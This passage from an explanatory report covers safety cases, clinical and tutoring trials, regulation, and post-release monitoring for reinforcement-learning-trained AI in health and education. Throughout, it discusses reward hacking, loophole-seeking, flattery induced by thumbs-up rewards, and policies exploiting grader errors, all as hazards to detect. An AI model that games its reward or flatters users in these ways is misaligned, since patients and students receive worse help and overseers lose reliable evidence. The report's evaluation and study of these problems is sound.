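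Deng and colleagues also built a simulator that uses a few smaller runs to predict when loophole-seeking will take over. Its median error was 11.3 per cent, compared with 23.5 per cent for an estimate from five full runs. The method needs a program that can recognize the exploit, which is easier to write for coding tasks than for medical advice.

### How many cases rule out a rare failure

If a model fails with probability p on each independent case, the chance of seeing no failures in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent:

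upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If the true failure rate were higher than this bound, a test with no failures would happen less than 5 per cent of the time.

| Cases, all without failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Murphy and Saenz's pain task had two high-risk test cases. Even if a model had handled both correctly, its failure rate on such patients could have been as high as 78 per cent. Reducing that upper limit to 1 per cent would take 299 high-risk cases without a failure, or 473 with one failure. Only one in 30 cases in that test set was high-risk, so a sample with the same mix would need about 9,000 cases to include 299 high-risk ones. It is much easier to seek out emergencies or write them.

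The same calculation applies to real patients. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) reports that none of 100 patients' conversations with AMIE, Google's diagnostic chatbot, had to be stopped for safety reasons. The upper bound on the rate of such stops is therefore about 3 per cent. But the study excluded people who needed emergency care, so this bound doesn't apply to patients like the woman with the tight chest.

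The formula assumes that the test cases resemble those in real use and that someone notices every failure. If a grader misses half of the failures, 299 apparent successes can't support a bound lower than about 2 per cent. The formula also assumes that the cases are independent, so repeating one case 12 times doesn't count as 12 cases.

### Safety cases and AMLAS

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) note in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* that regulations and standards for nuclear energy, medical devices and air-traffic control already require safety cases.

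The argument starts with a claim and breaks it into smaller claims that evidence can support. A developer might claim that a health assistant is safe enough for adults asking about new symptoms. One smaller claim would be that it sends people with emergencies to emergency care, and the evidence would be its results from several hundred emergency cases. The safety case must also state its assumptions, for example that every user can reach an ambulance service, because the argument no longer holds if one of them is false.

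Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, introduced a method for building these arguments, known as AMLAS. It has six stages, which developers follow while building the model:

1. Define the system's use and the hazards to which the model could contribute.
2. Turn the safety requirements for the system into requirements for the model.
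3. Justify the data for training and testing.
4. Train the model and record the design choices.
5. Verify the model on cases that its developers haven't seen.
6. Check that it remains safe within the whole system, and monitor it in use.

Each stage contributes part of the argument, and developers may have to return to an earlier stage if a later one fails. NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* (2023) warns that a model can perform well without being safe, because it can score well on data that contain few rare conditions. It recommends that clinicians as well as engineers help identify hazards.

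AMLAS was designed for supervised learning. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to reinforcement learning. The adapted version requires developers to record the reward function and a separate team to write verification tests that the developers can't see. Some of these tests should target reward hacking.

The method was demonstrated on a simulated delivery vehicle that had to reach its destination in at least 60 per cent of missions and spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. In 500 random trials, it reached the destination 60.8 per cent of the time and averaged 15.5 steps in unsafe zones. In 250 trials that started near an obstacle, the figures were 57.6 per cent and 23.5 steps, so it failed both requirements. Even in the random trials, the average of 15.5 steps doesn't show that every mission stayed within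 20.

### The AI Clinician

The AI Clinician recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis. It isn't a language model, and it chooses among only 25 combinations of doses. Its developers trained it by reinforcement learning on hospital records. The reward was positive if a patient was alive 90 days after admission to intensive care and negative if the patient had died.

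Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) applied AMLAS to this system in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. A reward based on survival doesn't directly identify a dangerous dose, so they used expert opinion and published research to define four hazardous scenarios. They then counted how often clinicians had made each hazardous decision when the patient's condition made it possible. Central venous pressure, which appears in two of the scenarios, is a rough guide to whether a patient has too little or too much fluid.

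| Patient's condition | Hazardous decision | Decision points with this condition | Clinicians made the decision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Low blood pressure | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 53.7 |
| B. High blood pressure | Maximum dose of vasopressor | 118,869 | 2.5 |
| C. Low blood pressure and low central venous pressure | No fluid | 661 | 53.8 |
| D. Normal blood pressure, high central venous pressure and a large build-up of fluid | Maximum dose of fluid | 9,409 | 37.4 |

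The AI Clinician made significantly fewer hazardous decisions than the clinicians in scenarios A, B and D. The difference in scenario C, which had far fewer decision points, was not statistically significant.

Festor and colleagues then retrained the system with a penalty of 30 points for every decision that matched a scenario. They found by trial and error that this penalty was large enough to change the system's behaviour. The table gives the totals across 984,269 decision points.

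| Who decided | Hazardous decisions | Share of all decisions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 21,489 | 2.2 |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 | 2.0 |
| Retrained AI Clinician | 18,929 | 1.9 |

The retrained system made 12 per cent fewer hazardous decisions than the clinicians and about 6 per cent fewer than the original system. This improvement is modest, since the retrained system still made almost 19,000 hazardous decisions. A penalty only lowers the reward for such decisions, whereas a fixed limit on actions, like the one in Olukola and Rahimi's simulated tutor, could have blocked them.

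The totals come from the training records and cover only the scenarios that the new reward penalized. They show that the penalty worked as intended, but not that treatment became safer overall. Festor and colleagues name other hazards that a finished system would have to avoid, such as giving large amounts of fluid to patients with heart failure.

The comparison with clinicians needs similar caution, because a decision that matches a hazardous scenario isn't always a mistake. Some of the patients with untreated low blood pressure were probably near the end of life, and some with certain kinds of brain haemorrhage may have needed high blood pressure.

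### Why old records are a weak test

Festor and colleagues also used records of patients treated by doctors to estimate how much reward each policy would earn, a method called *off-policy evaluation*. The estimates were 0 for the clinicians, 99.5 for the original AI Clinician and 90 for the retrained one. The retrained system's estimate includes the new penalties, so its lower value doesn't necessarily mean worse survival. The study didn't use either version to treat patients.

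The records cover only the doctors' decisions, so one way to evaluate a new policy is to give more weight to patients whose doctors happened to choose what the policy would have chosen. These patients quickly become scarce as the number of decisions grows. If the doctor and the policy agree half the time, they agree on all ten decisions for only one patient in 1,024. A database of 5,000 patients would contain about five such patients, and one more death among them could change the estimate greatly.

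Doctors also act on reasons that the records don't show. Suppose they withhold vasopressors from patients with low blood pressure who otherwise look well. Many of those patients will recover, so withholding the drug looks safe in the data. A policy that learns to withhold the drug from sicker patients too could harm them. Consistent with this concern, Festor and colleagues found that clinicians were more likely to leave low blood pressure untreated in patients with less organ failure.

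Finally, the estimate leaves out disability if the reward does. The critical-care review by Liu and colleagues describes a policy for choosing medicines that its developers estimated, also from records, would cut hospital mortality by 4.4 per cent. The review calls for tests in real clinical settings.

### From doses to written replies

Much of the safety argument for the AI Clinician could also apply to a language model. Clinicians can define hazards, developers can count how often they occur before and after training, and both can compare the model with human practice. If the results are poor, the developers can change the reward and test again. A tutor would need its own list of hazards, such as telling a student that a wrong step is correct or asking another question when the student is stuck.

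Detecting a hazard is harder in free text. A program can check for untreated low blood pressure by comparing a few numbers, but it can't easily tell whether a reply makes clear that the woman with the tight chest needs an ambulance, so a person or a grader has to judge that. The safety case then has to include evidence about the grader, because a policy can exploit its mistakes, as Mahmoud and colleagues' exploitation rate showed. Developers also can't check every possible reply as they could check 25 actions, and old records contain no outcomes for replies that nobody has sent.

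Researchers have begun to adapt hazard testing to conversations. *MATRIX* (Lim, He and colleagues, 2025) combined hazard scenarios with simulated patients to test five language-model systems in 2,100 dialogues. *When Patients Cut In* (2026) gives a language-model judge a written list of hazards for each conversation. In one example, the clinical agent fails if it never asks about eye redness, or if it asks so many things at once that the patient answers only one. The judge's instructions treat missing a hazard as worse than raising a false alarm. This makes sense for a safety test, although people then have to review more false alarms.

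There appears to be no published safety case for a language model trained by reinforcement learning to tutor students or advise patients. The closest example is in Aftab's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Safety Assurance for Patient-Facing Clinical Conversational Agents (CAs)*, and covers a conversational agent used in NHS hospitals. That agent sorts what patients say into categories and uses those categories to choose its next action, so engineers can trace a hazard to a specific mistake, such as putting a symptom in the wrong category. A language model that writes its own replies has no such categories to check.

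*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) offers a broader template for AI systems that also covers issues such as privacy and equity. It could help developers organize a safety case, but they would still need evidence about their own model.

### Reward reports

A safety case depends on knowing what a system was trained to do and why. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes recording this in a *reward report*, in which designers explain what the system optimizes, what they expect it to do, and what evidence would show that they were wrong. They update the report when the system changes or people use it in new ways.

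Developers publish model cards, which describe a model's intended use and performance. Gilbert and colleagues argue that even a series of model cards wouldn't be enough, because the cards don't explain why designers chose an objective or how use of the system may change its effects. An earlier paper, *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), proposed completing reward reports before deployment. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) describes a report with six sections, including one on performance measures and likely failures and another on how designers will answer to the people affected.

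When OpenAI added users' thumbs-up clicks to GPT-4o's reward, it could have written in a reward report that the clicks were meant to measure helpfulness and that increased flattery would be evidence against this. OpenAI would then have had a specific reason to test for flattery before release, although the report itself wouldn't have detected it.

### The risk of confirmation

One objection to safety cases is that they invite confirmation bias. The people who write them set out to argue that a system is safe, so they may look for supporting evidence and explain away contrary evidence. A team that wants to release its model could also choose hazards that the model already handles well.

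Defenders of safety cases reply that someone other than its authors should try to find flaws in the argument. Paterson and colleagues require verification to be independent of development, with an "adversarial mindset" and realistic cases likely to cause trouble. Critics can also write *defeaters*, specific reasons a claim might be false. For the claim that an assistant recognizes heart attacks, a defeater might be that every test patient described crushing chest pain. The developers would then have to test patients with less typical symptoms or narrow the claim. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) examines how to check the quality of defeaters written by language models.

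This reply is convincing only if the critics are independent and a failed test can delay the release. After the delivery vehicle failed its targeted tests, Imrie and colleagues advised revisiting the verification plan as well as the training plan. Revising the verification plan is reasonable if the tests were badly designed, but a team could also use the revision to loosen the tests until the model passes. Keeping the original plan and recording every change would make such loosening easier to spot.

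Even independent critics can't test for hazards that nobody has imagined. Paterson and colleagues describe a system that supports prostate cancer diagnosis. Its developers had already used AMLAS, but deployment revealed hazards they had not identified during design. In one, the system correctly detected cancer but marked too little of the affected tissue.

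## Trials, regulation and monitoring in schools and clinics

Some hazards appear only after release, as the developers of the prostate-cancer software discovered. Tests with simulated users are also unreliable for predicting benefits. In a *randomized trial*, researchers assign people by chance to use a system or go without it, so a later difference between the groups is probably due to the system.

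Language models can perform much worse when people use them than when they are tested alone. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave about 1,300 people written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong. Language models given the scenarios directly named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent, no better than people using their usual sources. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji discussed this research and advised patients not to use public chatbots for diagnosis or for deciding how urgently they need care.

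A trial evaluates the whole product, including the prompt, the interface and the staff. Students may learn more despite a poor reward because a good teacher made up for it, or may not benefit from a sound reward because they couldn't log in. To test the reward itself, researchers would have to randomize people between two copies of a model that differ only in their training reward. The Taipei trial by Chung and colleagues comes closest, but it compared a learned sequence of practice problems with a fixed one, rather than comparing two rewards.

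### LearnLM on the Eedi platform

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial of LearnLM, Google's teaching version of Gemini, with 165 students aged 13 to 15 in five UK secondary schools. The students used Eedi, a maths platform that intervenes when a student gets the first question of a short unit wrong.

In the trial, 91 students got a written hint about their probable misconception. The other 74 chatted with a tutor. The software randomly assigned each chat either to a human tutor working alone or to LearnLM, which drafted the messages. A human tutor read every draft and could approve, edit or replace it before the student saw it.

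| Correct answers (%) | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM, reviewed by a tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second attempt | 65.4 | 91.2 | 93.0 |
| Any question in the unit after the help | 86.8 | 94.9 | 95.4 |
| First question of the next unit | 56.2 | 60.7 | 66.2 |

The last row is the best measure of learning, because students answered a question on a new topic before getting any help with it. LearnLM's lead over human tutors was 5.5 points, with a 95 per cent credible interval from −1.4 to 12.4. LearnLM with review was therefore probably better than a tutor alone, but the result is also consistent with no difference. The trial had no later test, and such a test could not have separated the effects of the two kinds of tutoring, because the same students received both.

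Google has disclosed that it used reinforcement learning for an earlier version of LearnLM. In *LearnLM* (2024), raters judged how well each reply followed teaching instructions given at the start of the conversation, such as not revealing the answer, and Google trained a reward model on their judgements. The reward therefore measured whether the tutor followed instructions, not whether anyone learned. The trial used a version built on a newer Gemini model, and its report says only that Google had fine-tuned that version for teaching.

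A second trial will follow 1,525 students in ten UK schools for 12 weeks, according to Eedi's *Launched*.

### Larger tutoring trials in 2026

*Teaching with Gemini* (LearnLM Team and Fab AI, 2026) enrolled 1,763 students in 48 maths classes in Sierra Leone. Half the classes used Gemini's Guided Learning feature in about half their maths lessons for eight weeks. Teachers planned these lessons, had students work with Gemini in pairs, and led a discussion afterwards, but they did not approve each message.

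The Gemini classes gained 0.258 standard deviations more than the other classes on tests that an outside firm wrote and scored. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.027 to 0.488, so the true gain could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly half a standard deviation. The other classes had ordinary lessons, so the gain could come partly from the pair work or the novelty of the tablets. The report doesn't describe Gemini's training reward.

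Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation*, tested Medly, a tutor that gives students practice in writing answers to science exam questions. Students in England had either Medly or their usual revision materials for four weeks. Those with Medly scored 2.56 marks higher on a 35-mark test, or 0.33 standard deviations. But 33.2 per cent of the control group and 27.7 per cent of the Medly group missed the final test. If weaker students were more likely to drop out of one group than the other, the comparison would be biased. An AI system marked the tests before teachers checked them, so the scores depended on both the AI's marking and the teachers' checks.

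*StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutoring, human tutoring and no tutoring among 2,383 people taking practice tests for the GRE, an exam for admission to graduate school. The AI tutors were existing models with two added prompts. AI and human tutoring produced equivalent gains, meaning within 0.25 standard deviations of each other, a margin almost as large as the whole gain in Sierra Leone.

These trials are encouraging for tutoring products, but none compared different training rewards or reported a test given weeks after the tutoring ended.

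### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its AI Consult software sends a clinician's typed notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which returns advice and a green, yellow or red signal. Red means a critical concern, but the clinician can still ignore the signal.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom and colleagues, 2025), the first large study, found that across 39,849 visits, clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than those without it. However, errors are a surrogate for patient outcomes, since many patients recover despite a mistake and others get worse despite good care.

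Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then ran a randomized trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They assigned 103 clinicians at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, or suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis.

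Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2 per cent) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0 per cent) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. Adjustment reversed the direction of the difference partly because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. At one clinic, for example, the trial analysed 329 patients with AI Consult and 24 without.

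The trial therefore doesn't show that AI Consult improved health, although it could have missed a modest benefit. The researchers designed it to detect a fall in failures from 2 to 1 per cent. Detecting a fall from 2 to 1.5 per cent with the same statistical power and allowance for clustering would take about 32,000 patients.

Six family physicians reviewed the written records of 2,000 visits and were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had AI Consult. Patients were equally satisfied in both groups, so a reward based on satisfaction would not have reflected the better notes. But rewarding a clinical assistant for better notes could raise its score without a detectable change in patients' health.

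A Nairobi clinician told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her catch a heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. A trial of this size can't show how often that happens.

The paper specifies the model, the prompt and the settings but doesn't describe how OpenAI trained GPT-4o. OpenAI has said elsewhere that it used reinforcement learning, which at one point drew on users' thumbs-up clicks. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in designing or analysing the trial.

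### Rules for clinical software in the United States

In 2016, Congress excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the law's four conditions:

1. The software doesn't analyse medical images or signals.
2. It displays or analyses medical information.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions.
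4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently.

Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the fourth condition is meant to keep professionals from relying primarily on the software. A tool like AI Consult might qualify for the exclusion, but an assistant built to diagnose the woman with the tight chest would not, because she isn't a health professional. The CITI Program, which trains researchers in regulation, notes that the FDA generally treats decision support for patients and caregivers as a device.

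The fourth condition gives weaker protection when a language model writes the explanation. Chen and colleagues' outcome-only model answered mostly from memory and added citations afterwards, so a doctor could review those citations without learning what had produced the answer. Gonzalez and Newberger point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) that the revised guidance doesn't specifically mention AI. The FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software the day after publishing the revised guidance, according to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026).

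If software counts as a device, a significant change normally needs a new FDA review. A *predetermined change control plan* lets the agency authorize specified changes in advance. In it, the developer describes the planned changes, how it will make and test them, and their benefits and risks. For example, a plan might allow retraining on new conversations as long as the updated model still recognizes at least a set proportion of emergencies.

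Such a plan could also control changes to the reward. Suppose the developer starts rewarding shorter replies and the model stops mentioning chest pain as a reason to return to hospital. The update could pass if the plan requires tests only of emergency recognition, but the developer would have to justify the change if the plan lists the reward as part of the training method.

### Rules in Europe and international guidance

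The EU AI Act places most of its duties on "high-risk" systems. In education, these include systems that evaluate what students have learned, even if the results are used only to guide teaching. A tutor that assesses students and selects their next lesson could fall under this rule, while one that only answers questions might not. In medicine, AI is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and an outside body must assess the device.

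Developers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, make human oversight possible, keep technical documentation, monitor the system after release and report serious incidents. An amendment has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as education, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, *National Law Review*, 2026).

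For schools in England, the Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026) sets product safety standards for developers and suppliers. They address several of the behaviours that faulty rewards encourage:

- Tutors should start with hints and show a full solution only after a genuine attempt.
- They should avoid flattery and should not prolong use for engagement or revenue.
- They should avoid persistent questioning without a clear teaching purpose.
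- Developers should test new versions before release.
- Developers should publish a plan for monitoring effects on children's development, with outcome measures and review dates.

The standards could still be hard to apply. A tutor can satisfy the rule on hints by asking a stuck student one useless question after another, and a school would have to decide when the questions had stopped helping.

In 2024, the World Health Organization published guidance on large multi-modal models, which handle text, images and other data. The guidance covers their use in diagnosis, patient advice, medical education and research. It recommends that governments require independent audits after large-scale release, with results broken down by characteristics such as age, race and disability.

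| Rules | Do they bind developers? | What they require about the reward |
|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance on decision support | No, but the law it interprets does | No specific test, only a reviewable basis for each recommendation |
| FDA change control plans | The guidance doesn't, but an authorized plan limits which changes need no new review | A description of retraining methods, which could include the reward |
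| EU AI Act | Yes, once the duties apply | Documentation of what a high-risk system is designed to optimize |
| England's education standards | No, though they refer to laws that do | No specific test, only expectations about behaviour and testing |
| WHO guidance | No | No specific test, only recommendations on design, data and impact |

The EU requirement comes closest to a reward report. A developer would have to state, for example, that it optimized a tutor for simulated students' test scores. But that statement wouldn't prove that optimizing for those scores leads to learning, so a regulator would need to measure learning separately.

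### Monitoring after release

Products change faster than researchers can evaluate them. Harrison and colleagues call educational AI a "moving intervention", because the model, the content and the way schools use it may all differ by the time a trial is published. During the Sierra Leone trial, Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.0 Pro after six weeks, so the result reflects both models. The Penda paper names the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, although enrolment began in April.

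Developers can test every new version on a set of hazard cases before releasing it. For a health assistant, the set would include emergencies that earlier versions missed. Some cases should stay secret and change regularly, because developers learn less from a passing result when they have kept adjusting the model until it passed those same cases.

This quick check doesn't measure learning or health. Harrison and colleagues propose repeating small randomized trials across schools and versions, then combining the results. But a simple trial needs about 390 students in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gain of 0.2 standard deviations, and about 1,570 for a gain of 0.1.

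Monitoring should also include delayed tests. Each month, a school could give randomly chosen students a short unaided quiz on methods they had practised with the tutor a month earlier. The timing of a test can considerably change the estimate of a tutor's benefit. In the October 2026 revision of the undergraduate experiment by Contractor and Reyes, which replaces their earlier estimates, the AI group's lead fell from 7.2 to 3.9 percentage points within a week.

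The equivalent for patients is follow-up. In the Penda trial, research assistants who didn't know which clinicians had AI Consult phoned patients after 3 and 14 days. They lost contact with only 90 of 9,702. Follow-up would be much harder for a health chatbot, because many users are anonymous and those who don't respond may include the sickest.

*Incident reports* can reveal severe harms that are too rare for a trial to measure. In the Penda trial, investigators had 48 hours after learning of a serious event to report it to an independent safety board, which could recommend stopping the trial. The board received reports of 27 hospital admissions and 6 deaths across both groups, and reviewers judged none related to AI Consult. The researchers warn that this doesn't prove the tool is as safe as usual care, since detecting modest differences in such rare events could take more than 100,000 patients.

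Reports also depend on someone recognizing the harm. If the woman with the tight chest takes an antacid and dies at home, people may not connect her death with the chatbot. A rise in reports could also come from more people using the system or staff getting better at noticing its mistakes.

Average results can hide unequal benefits. In Sierra Leone, the estimated gain was 0.195 standard deviations larger for each standard deviation increase in a student's starting score. A student who started one standard deviation below average would therefore gain about 0.06 standard deviations, and a student who started one above would gain about 0.45. In the Medly trial, the estimated gain was 0.28 for disadvantaged students and 0.35 for others. This difference could easily be due to chance, and the trial had too few disadvantaged students to rule out zero benefit for them.

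### Human review and over-reliance

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly. Review protects people only if reviewers notice mistakes and correct them.

The tutors on Eedi approved 74.4 per cent of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged. Their most common reason for editing was pacing, often because LearnLM kept asking questions after a student had lost patience. The edits show that the tutors exercised judgement, but not how many errors they missed.

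The trial report puts LearnLM's factual errors at five, or 0.1 per cent of all drafts. By its description, however, tutors looked for these errors among the 926 drafts they had edited or rewritten, so the check would have missed any false statement that a tutor had approved. LearnLM's true error rate could therefore be higher.

A heavier workload could make review less reliable. Most of the tutors said LearnLM's most useful feature was helping them support several students at once. Each extra conversation leaves less time to read a draft, so a school that assigns more students to each tutor can't assume that the trial's safety results still apply. The trial provides even less evidence about using LearnLM without a reviewer.

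To measure over-reliance, developers could insert known errors into drafts during practice sessions. If tutors approved 10 of 50 false statements, their review would be missing about a fifth of such errors. Developers could repeat the test with more conversations per tutor to find the workload at which tutors start to miss more errors.

Clinicians in the Penda trial, by contrast, seemed to follow too little of the advice. Physicians judged 91.8 per cent of 1,000 red alerts definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, yet clinicians followed only 19.5 per cent completely and another 57.3 per cent in part. The physicians considered the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow the advice unjustified in 71.6 per cent of cases. But 4.2 per cent of the alerts were unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, so telling clinicians to follow every alert would create a new risk.

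### Usage data as the next reward

Monitoring produces the kind of immediate scores developers need for reinforcement learning, such as counts of the questions a student answers, the drafts a tutor approves and the alerts a doctor follows. If developers train the next version on these counts, measures meant to check the system become its proxy reward.

Students who answered more questions on Medly scored higher, by about 0.18 marks for each extra question. Harrison and colleagues warn that the difference may reflect motivation or ability. A reward based on the number of questions answered could teach the tutor to ask easier ones, since students can finish more of them in half an hour.

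Chung and colleagues' analysis suggests that their students learned more partly because they were more engaged. The researchers in Sierra Leone wrote that high usage showed "just as much promise" as the improvement in test scores. Engagement may well help learning in both settings, but a tutor rewarded for it could overuse encouragement, as Olukola and Rahimi's simulated tutor did.

Reviewers' decisions make better training data, but a model trained on them also learns their mistakes. If an Eedi tutor approved a false explanation, a reward for approval would reinforce it. If Penda rewarded alerts that clinicians followed, it would train on decisions that the physicians had mostly considered unjustified. The model could raise its reward by giving clinicians advice they already agreed with, while warning them less often about mistakes they didn't expect.

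Under England's standards, developers should not use personal data for further training without a lawful basis, or students' work without permission. The EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later training. Following these rules does not establish whether a particular click is a good reward. Developers could check this before training by comparing the clicks with expert reviews, delayed tests or patient follow-up. If they keep those measures out of the reward, they can still use them to test the next version.
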